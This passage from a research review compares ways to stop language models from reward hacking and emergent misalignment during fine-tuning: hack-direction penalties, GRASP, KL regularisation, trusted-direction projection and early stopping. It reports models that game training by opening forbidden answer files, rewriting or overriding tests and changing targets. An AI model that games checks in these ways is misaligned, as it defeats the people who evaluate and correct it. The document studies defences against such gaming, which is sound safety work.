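If an honest attempt and a peeking one both earn 1 but score −1 and +1, their rewards become 1.4 and 0.6, so training favours the honest one. (The penalty shrinks when rewards within the group hardly vary.)

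Without the penalty, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Penalising a random direction changed nothing. Every penalty based on a hack direction suppressed opening the file within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98. Discarding the attempts that opened the file, which requires no direction, worked in only one of three runs.

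"Honest" here means only that the model did not open the file. The target is always the lowest number in the range, so a model can earn full reward by learning this pattern. Fel and colleagues treat this as the legitimate solution, but someone else might call it an accident of how they built the problems. On that view, a training run that stops the model from opening the file could still fail to prevent a second exploit, which is always choosing the lowest number.

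Fel and colleagues tried two sources for the direction. The first was the base model's own permitted and forbidden file calls, so that direction was made for the exploit it had to prevent. The second was a set of synthetic solutions to general software tasks, some correct and some hacks. A direction from these examples has to work in a new setting, and probably against a new exploit too, unless the hacks happened to include reading hidden answers. I think the second source is the closest the experiment comes to showing that a direction covers an unfamiliar hack.

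### What carried over to chess

Fel and colleagues then tested the finished models on 512 chess puzzles, with a forbidden file that contained the best move. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Model | Opened the forbidden file | Solved without opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Before Countdown training | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Trained without a penalty | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Penalised, scored on its own activations | At most 0.004 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
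| Penalised, scored by a separate frozen model | At most 0.004 | 0.71 |

The penalty was not active during the chess test, so the direction found on Countdown was not directly preventing hacking there. The models carried over behaviour they had already learned in training. The exploit was also the same in both games, since each involved opening a file that contains the answer. The result shows that penalised training affects more than the task on which it took place, but it doesn't show how the models would behave if the chess program had some other flaw.

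A useful control would be to train the model on Countdown with the forbidden file removed, because practice at solving problems without peeking might reduce peeking on chess even without a penalty on the hack direction.

### A shortcut direction from sentences about other subjects

Wu and Tang derived a shortcut direction from sentences unrelated to coding and used it against models that rewrote their own tests. Many of the sentences were still about gaming a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem because the metric counts closures. The direction therefore carried over from descriptions of one kind of cheating to the practice of another, but the fault was much the same in both.

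Their penalty multiplies the reward of any attempt that scores above the average for its group:

r′ = r × (1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)))

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average and α sets the strength. Attempts at or below the average keep their reward. (Wu and Tang write that the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but that would be identical for every attempt at a problem, so they presumably mean the last token of the attempt.)

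A successful hack receives a reward of 3.5, and an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests receives 0.5. For a hack with z = 1, the penalty reduces the reward to about 0.94 when α is 1, which is still better than honest failure, and to about −1.62 when α is 2. This probably explains why the hacking rate of Phi-4-mini-instruct fell from 84.0% to 24.9% between these two strengths and then levelled off. At α = 2, the penalty makes any positive reward negative if the response's score is above average, even if the response is a correct solution.

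The table shows how often the trained models hacked the tests when they could still rewrite them, and the share of LeetCode coding problems they solved when they could not rewrite the tests. "Removed while generating" means Wu and Tang projected the shortcut direction out of the activations while the model wrote its training attempts.

| Model | Treatment | Hacking | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
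| Phi-4-mini-instruct | None | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | Removed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | Penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Removed while generating | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Penalty | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 75.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Penalty | 16.0% | 24.5% |

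Much of the lost ability came back, though Phi-4-mini-instruct solved 15.2% of the problems when trained without access to the tests. Wu and Tang think removing the direction worked less well because the model could find ways around the removal. Another possible reason is that any remaining hacks still earned full reward.

This penalty also left more hacking than the Countdown penalty did. It compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem, so if all of them are hacks, those with below-average scores still earn a reward of 3.5. Fel and colleagues' penalty has the same limitation in principle, but Qwen3.5-9B peeked in only 15% of its first attempts, so its groups of attempts at each problem would have contained many honest ones for comparison.

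### Whether a direction stays usable

Reusing a direction also requires that it keep its meaning while the model trains. Wu and Tang extracted their three directions again after reinforcement learning, and each had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original, both in a model that had learned to hack and in one that had no opportunity to hack during training. This is reassuring, but neither model had trained under the penalty, which is when one would most expect the directions to change.

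Fel and colleagues examined penalised models and found that the penalty's effect depends on how it enters training. If training treats the score as a fixed number when computing the gradient, it can lower the penalty only by making high-scoring attempts rarer. If the gradient also passes through the score, training can instead change the activations that accompany the same attempt. On Countdown, the original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden calls fell from 0.98 to 0.57 in the second case and stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 otherwise. A newly fitted probe reached at least 0.97 every time, so the activations still contained the information in a different form. Peeking stayed low in both cases, so measuring only the hacking rate would have missed the difference.

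A drop in cosine similarity also doesn't always mean that a probe has stopped working. When Fel and colleagues penalised harmful answers in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average difference between activations on harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still separated the two nearly as well (its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.84).

### Unfamiliar exploits and unfamiliar faults

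The table sorts the experiments by what changed between finding the direction and measuring its effect.

| Experiment | Source of the direction | Fault measured | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Model trained on bad financial advice | Broad misalignment | Topic |
| Fel and colleagues, first direction | Forbidden file calls | Opening a forbidden file | Topic, in the chess test only |
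| Fel and colleagues, second direction | Hacks of software tasks | Opening a forbidden file | Topic and probably exploit |
| Wu and Tang | Sentences about gaming measures | Rewriting tests | Topic and exploit |

Each row for reward hacking ends in a single exploit, so it is unclear how many exploits one direction can cover. Two models can hack the same task in different ways. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could earn reward either by solving an arithmetic problem or by tampering with the files that define and check it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had first seen a few hacks in its fine-tuning data, cheated on 96.3% of problems, always by overriding the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen none, cheated on 60.7%, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. A direction taken from one model's hacks might miss the other's.

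There is some reason to hope that a direction found for one hack will cover others, because hacking spreads from one exploit to another. Khalifa and colleagues found that their models also cheated on ordinary coding benchmarks, where the hacks they counted were copying values from visible tests and returning fixed answers. But they did not look inside the models, so we don't know whether the same direction is behind all of these exploits.

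None of these experiments used directions found for one kind of fault to prevent another. Fel and colleagues applied their general approach to sycophancy, reward hacking and harmful answers, but built a separate direction for each. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since Wu and Tang's deception direction tracked reward hacking only weakly. However, how well a direction detects a behaviour may not show how well penalising it would control that behaviour. On Fel and colleagues' bird images, penalising a direction fitted to detect the background gave about 80% accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, while penalising a simple difference of averages gave about 90%. A direction that tracks reward hacking poorly might likewise work better as a penalty than its detection scores suggest, but testing this would require a training run.

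Targeting one fault can also make others better or worse, as the audit of preventative steering showed, so a trainer who relied on overlap between faults would need to know which way the others would change and by how much.

The missing experiment looks feasible. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have already found misalignment latents in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the same model learned to override its tests in Khalifa and colleagues' environment. A trainer could penalise those latents while training the model in that environment, count the hacks, and compare the result with penalising latents found from hacking. The latents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be less useful, because Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked in that environment, even after fine-tuning on data that contained hacks.

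## Controls that are given no description of the unwanted behaviour

A trainer worried about a fault that nobody has named may prefer a control that doesn't require a name for it, contrasting examples or a judge. The worry is realistic, since experts can miss such faults. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Some controls look for a statistical pattern in what fine-tuning changes. Others limit how much the model's outputs change, the directions in which its weights can change, or how long training lasts. All of them rely on an assumption about how unwanted learning differs from wanted learning.

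### Finding a spurious factor in the weight changes

GRASP, the method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, is based on the idea that unwanted generalisation results from how the training data was assembled. The choices that determine the task also determine what else the examples have in common, such as the voice of someone hiding a vulnerability. Because every example combines the task with that voice, training can make the voice more likely on all prompts, including ones unrelated to the task.

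LoRA adds a matrix of weight changes at each of many sites in the model. The paper approximates this matrix as proportional to the sum of one gradient matrix per training example, and splits each gradient into a spurious part and a task part:

gᵢ = Sᵢ + Tᵢ

It assumes that the spurious factor is coherent, which means that every example pushes the weights in the same way and only the amount varies:

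Sᵢ = αᵢ u vᵀ, with αᵢ > 0 and an average of a

Here v is a direction in the site's input and u is a direction in its output. The matrix u vᵀ maps the input's component along v to an output along u.

The task, by contrast, should be complex. Its gradient is Tᵢ = M + ξᵢ, where M is the average over examples and ξᵢ is independent noise that averages to zero and has a mean squared size of at most τ². The paper assumes that M is spread about evenly over r separate patterns. The strongest pattern then has a strength of at most ‖M‖/√r, where ‖M‖ is the overall size of M. Insecure code plausibly fits this assumption, since it includes database injection, buffer overflows, hard-coded passwords and many other errors.

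Finally, "spurious" means surprising to the pretrained model:

a ≫ ‖M‖ and a ≫ τ/√N

where N is the number of examples. Gradients are large where a model predicts badly. A pretrained model can already write code, but it has no reason to expect all code to come from someone concealing harm, and safety training makes that even less expected. The paper cites Betley and colleagues' educational control as support, although that control has replicated less well in a smaller model.

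Let u₁ and v₁ be the output and input directions of the strongest single pattern in the total weight change, which singular value decomposition finds. The identification theorem gives a lower bound on how well they match the spurious factor:

|u₁ · u| × |v₁ · v| ≥ 1 − 2‖M‖/(a√r) − (a noise term proportional to τ/(a√N))

With a = 10, ‖M‖ = 5, r = 25 and negligible noise, the match is at least 1 − 10/50 = 0.8, where 1 is perfect. If r is 1 instead, the lower bound is zero, so it doesn't guarantee any match.

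The proof puts a lower and an upper bound on the strength of the top pair, the strongest pattern in the average gradient. The average gradient has a strength of at least 10 − 1 = 9 along the true spurious pair, because the task can subtract no more than its own strongest pattern, which has strength 1. The top pair must be at least that strong. Its strength is also at most 10m + 1, where m is how well it matches the spurious pair. So 10m + 1 ≥ 9, and m is at least 0.8.

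The result assumes that the gradients stay the same throughout training. Real gradients shrink as the model learns what they push it towards, so the surprise fades. The result also follows mostly from the surprise assumption, since if a is ten times ‖M‖, the match is at least 0.8 even for a task with a single pattern. A version of the theorem in the paper's appendix requires only that the spurious factor exceed the strongest task pattern, ‖M‖/√r, which is easier to believe.

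The algorithm has three stages:

1. Fine-tune normally with LoRA and keep the final weight changes.
2. Compute u₁ and v₁ at every site and fix them.
3. Start again from the original model, and at every step replace each site's gradient G with G − (u₁ᵀ G v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ.

Suppose that u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 0) and that G has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4). The new rows are (0, 1) and (2, 4), so only one entry changes. The site can still learn to write along u₁ in response to other inputs, and it keeps whatever the original model already had along the pair. Projecting the whole output direction out of the gradient, as Nadaf did with the persona subspace, would have set the entire first row to zero. The AdamW optimiser rescales gradients and could let some of the blocked change back in, but in a test on 196 sites, the average alignment between the weight change and the blocked pair fell from 0.718 to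 0.015.

The appendix extends the method to a spurious factor with k patterns, provided that the weakest of them is stronger than the strongest task pattern. If the weakest spurious pattern has a strength of 5 and the strongest task pattern has a strength of 1, then ε = 1/5. The sine of the largest angle between the true subspace and the one GRASP finds is then at most ε/(1 − ε) = 0.25, which is an angle of about 14 degrees. To choose k, the trainer looks for the largest ratio between successive singular values. For values of 8, 6, 1.5 and 1.2, the largest ratio is 4, between the second and third values, so k is 2. If no clear gap appears at the same place across many sites, the theorem doesn't apply. The experiments all used k = 1.

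### What GRASP prevented

The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned, and how often the model wrote insecure code on 1,000 new tasks. The original model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time. "Labelled direction" uses GRASP's gradient projection with a direction computed from answers that a judge had labelled.

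| Method | Misaligned | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, about two epochs | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA directions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE directions | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, one epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

At two epochs, the model trained with GRASP had learned about as much of the task as the one trained with CAFT using PCA directions, and a third epoch closed most of the remaining gap without bringing misalignment back. This is encouraging because misalignment returned in longer runs with BLOCK-EM. The labelled direction did little at two epochs, which fits the failures of Grant and colleagues and of Nadaf. They also took directions from activations and removed them from gradients, whereas GRASP takes its directions from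 the weight changes themselves.

It is less clear that the blocked pattern was a misaligned persona. When the count includes incoherent answers, the misalignment rate was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0% with GRASP. Most of the bad answers were therefore incoherent, and GRASP removed those too. The strongest pattern may have been a general loss of normal chat behaviour, like the drift Drake and Eberstadt found in a related model. A run that blocked the second-strongest pair at each site, or a random pair, would help settle this, but the baselines include neither.

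Two smaller experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When the model was trained on bad medical advice, GRASP lowered the share of misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% (from roughly 20 answers to 4), and adherence to the narrow task stayed at 2.28 out of 5. Ablating the directions from the same decomposition in the activations during training gave 1.3% misaligned answers and higher adherence (2.85). Ablating them only while the model answered gave 0.3%, but adherence fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 prompts.

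The other experiment is more relevant to unforeseen faults because it used real text and a different kind of side effect. The training data were 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. A judge scored 600 continuations on unrelated political topics from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The average was 0.336 for the original model, 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP, which prevented 55% of the drift. Financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning. The original model scored 1.69, so fine-tuning made the model worse at finance as well as more right-leaning. GRASP might have improved both scores just by keeping the model closer to where it started.

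### Cases that break the assumptions

Unwanted behaviour can involve several unrelated features. Suppose five contractors write the answers for a customer-service data set, and each has a different fault, such as flattering customers or inventing refund policies. Each fault pushes the weights with a strength of 10, but on only a fifth of the examples, so its average strength is 2. If the strongest task pattern has a strength of 2.5, GRASP will block that pattern and leave all five faults. Raising k to 5 doesn't satisfy the theorem either, because every fault is weaker than the strongest task pattern.

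With a simple task, the wanted change may be the strongest pattern. If a trainer wants every answer in a fixed report format, all the examples push the model in the same direction. If the format has a strength of 5 and a spurious persona has a strength of 4, GRASP will block the format instead of the persona. The trainer would at least notice, because the model would not learn the task.

A failure that is harder to notice occurs when the model has already learned the unwanted correlation in pretraining. For example, reference letters may describe men as brilliant and women as warm. If the pretrained model already expects this, its gradients on such letters will be small and the pattern won't stand out. Even if GRASP identified the pattern perfectly, it would leave the original bias in place, because it blocks only new learning. The paper considers it correct that GRASP doesn't flag expected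 correlations, but an expected correlation can still be harmful.

A trainer may also want the model to learn a surprising correlation. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on answers about many diseases, where every answer ends by stating how confident the writer is. The habit is coherent, the medical content is complex, and a pretrained model would rarely expect the habit. All three assumptions hold, so GRASP will find and remove it. The paper leaves the trainer to address this problem by inspecting the directions, but the 32-billion-parameter model had 448 sites with one pair each. A trainer would probably need model-diffing tools to interpret them.

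### Penalising any change in the outputs

KL regularisation, which penalises any departure from the original model's outputs, selects no pattern at all. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, add the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the ordinary loss:

L = L_SFT + λ KL, with KL = Σ p log(p/p₀)

The sum runs over possible next tokens, and p and p₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give them. If training raises one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers the only alternative's from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9) ≈ 1.76. This value is the same whether the first token begins a harmful suggestion or a correct answer in a new language. The penalty therefore relies on the original outputs being a good default and on the model being able to learn the task without moving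 far from them.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a λ of 0.1 cut misaligned answers by about 91 to 92% on each of four data sets, covering insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. It also made the model learn less of the narrow task. After medical training, misaligned answers fell from 19.75% to 1.58% on general questions and from 51.7% to 35.8% on medical ones. A λ of 0.3 eliminated misaligned answers to the general questions, but it also reduced those to medical questions to 6.6%. Kaczér and colleagues calculate the divergence on the training data alone, so much of the protection may come from the model learning less of the bad advice. Calculating it on other prompts would protect behaviour outside the task more directly, but someone would have to choose those prompts.

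The penalty can block harmless learning too. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that + might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while the penalised model stayed at 0 to 1%, the same as before training. The penalised model did learn to answer questions in Faroese, scoring 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and zero for the original model. The penalty may mainly block learning of tasks that contradict something the model already predicts confidently. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy was 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% at a strength of 0.1 and 61.3% at 1.0, which is lower than the model's 66.3% before this training.

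Kaczér and colleagues also penalised the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. The penalty had almost no effect on misalignment or the narrow task, even when they made it a hundred times stronger. It was probably too weak at every setting they tried, so the result is weak evidence about activation penalties in general.

Training also still favours the general solution once a penalty is removed. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post on work by Soligo and colleagues, reports that a model which had learned the narrow task under KL regularisation became broadly misaligned when training continued without it. The general solution had a lower training loss and was more robust to small changes in the weights. Anyone who trains the model further on the same data would therefore have to keep the penalty.

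Comparing the KL penalty with methods that use a description shows roughly how much the description helps. BLOCK-EM did better than the KL penalty in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests, but preventative steering with an "evil" vector had more mixed results in Kaczér and colleagues' tests. On medical data, steering at a strength of 1.5 lowered misalignment to 1.46%, about as far as the KL penalty did, and kept more of the narrow task (49.5% compared with 35.8%). On code, steering was better on both measures. On legal and security advice, the two methods kept about the same amount of the narrow task at similar misalignment rates.

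Mixing general chat examples into the training data also needs no description of the unwanted behaviour, and in these tests it interfered less with the narrow task. Adding 5% chat examples to the medical data lowered misalignment to 4.4%, with a narrow-task score of 52.0%. But in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, mixing left hidden misalignment that appeared when prompts contained cues from the training data.

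### Keeping reinforcement learning in trusted directions

GRASP blocks one pattern and allows the rest. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, do the reverse, allowing a few directions and blocking everything else. They first run a small number of supervised steps on clean data and decompose the resulting weight changes. During reinforcement learning, they replace each weight matrix's gradient G with

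G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the K strongest output directions from the clean steps, and Λ weights each by its share of their total strength. If three directions have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the projection multiplies the gradient's components along them by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and removes its components along all other output directions. The projection does not restrict the input directions.

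The idea came from comparing a clean run with one that learned to hack. In the clean run, the main direction of the weight changes at step 20 had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the main direction at step 80. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and a few layers fell below 0.1. This is only a correlation, since any large change of strategy, not just hacking, might rotate the updates.

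Deng and colleagues tested the projection on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving them. Under ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. The table gives the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Highest | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
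| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Two general methods for smoothing training also collapsed to zero by the second epoch. The projection's higher peaks suggest that it did more than slow everything down, though a control with random directions would be better evidence.

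The projection may delay hacking more than it prevents it. With five or ten directions, the model avoided hacking only until about step 200. Deng and colleagues' batch sizes imply that two epochs take about 190 steps, so the last column may show results from just before those runs began to hack. With one direction, the model had not reached full hacking by step 400. Deng and colleagues present the study as preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of loophole.

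Unlike a penalty on a known hack direction, their method needs no description of the hack. It needs examples that teach the task honestly, but a trainer can't be sure those examples are free of an exploit nobody has noticed. It also assumes that honest learning keeps using the directions of the first few supervised steps (the trusted directions) and that learning to hack requires other directions. The method would not block a hack that uses the trusted directions, and it might block a new, legitimate way of solving problems. A trainer could avoid the need for separate clean data by taking the trusted directions from the start of the reinforcement learning run, but in this case would have had to do so well before step 50.

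### Stopping before the unwanted behaviour appears

Early stopping assumes that a model learns the task before it learns the unwanted behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two at successive checkpoints on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about being betrayed. They set the stopping point at the last checkpoint where the copy trained on insecure code did not score significantly worse than the other.

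Only seven runs, from five of the models, became misaligned. By the stopping point, these runs had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill on average, and five of the seven had learned at least 90%. The right moment to stop varied even within one model, so a trainer can't fix the number of steps in advance. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 of 40 with one random seed, when it had learned 96.6% of the task, but only until step 12 with another, when it had learned 75.1%.

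Early stopping worked much less well for bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on the same test, on average 38.6% of the way through training, and Schreiber and Goldstein could never stop before this happened and still keep 90% of the task performance. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found no learning-rate schedule that fitted risky financial advice equally well but generalised better. Early stopping may work mainly when the task is far in meaning from the unwanted behaviour. Even then, it may leave a tendency that ordinary prompts don't reveal, since the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

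GRASP's surprise assumption implies the opposite order of learning, because if the spurious factor has the largest gradient from the start, the model should learn it first. Both accounts could be true if the weights move towards the persona early but the model's answers change only after that movement passes some threshold. Tracking the weights and the answers through the same training run would test this.

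If a company's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints, a lower learning rate is a possible substitute. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, which kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

### Choosing a strength without a known fault

These controls differ in how much computation they require. GRASP requires a complete extra fine-tune. The KL penalty adds one pass through the original model at each step, and trusted directions need only a short warm-up. Early stopping shortens training, but the trainer has to test many checkpoints and, in Schreiber and Goldstein's version, train a second model on good data.

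The larger drawback is that a general constraint limits wanted changes as well as unforeseen ones, so someone has to decide how strong to make it. That decision usually relies on a test for a known fault. Kaczér and colleagues chose a λ of 0.1 because it cut emergent misalignment by more than 90% while keeping some of the narrow task. Early stopping depends even more directly on the test. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, when tested on the unfinished sentences, seemed safe until step 36, by which point it had learned 98.5% of the task. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it seemed safe only until step 3, when it had learned 5.9%. A trainer who used only the unfinished sentences would have kept a less truthful model. GRASP is less exposed to this problem because its main setting, k, comes from the singular values.

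A trainer who doesn't know of any unwanted behaviour could still measure performance on the wanted task and choose the strongest constraint that preserves most of it. The table applies this rule to the five KL strengths that Kaczér and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 1.0. Here, the constraint must preserve at least 90% of the narrow behaviour.

| Training data | Strength chosen | Misaligned, no penalty | Misaligned, with penalty |
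|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.03 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Bad legal advice | 0.01 | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.03 | 19.8% | 10.3% |
| Bad security advice | 0.01 | 26.3% | 19.6% |

The rule would have prevented most of the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code but very little of that caused by legal advice. These are severe cases because the original model avoids the narrow task, and the penalty hinders learning it from the start. On the Faroese questions, a strength of 0.1 did not hurt performance, so the rule would have allowed a much stronger constraint there.
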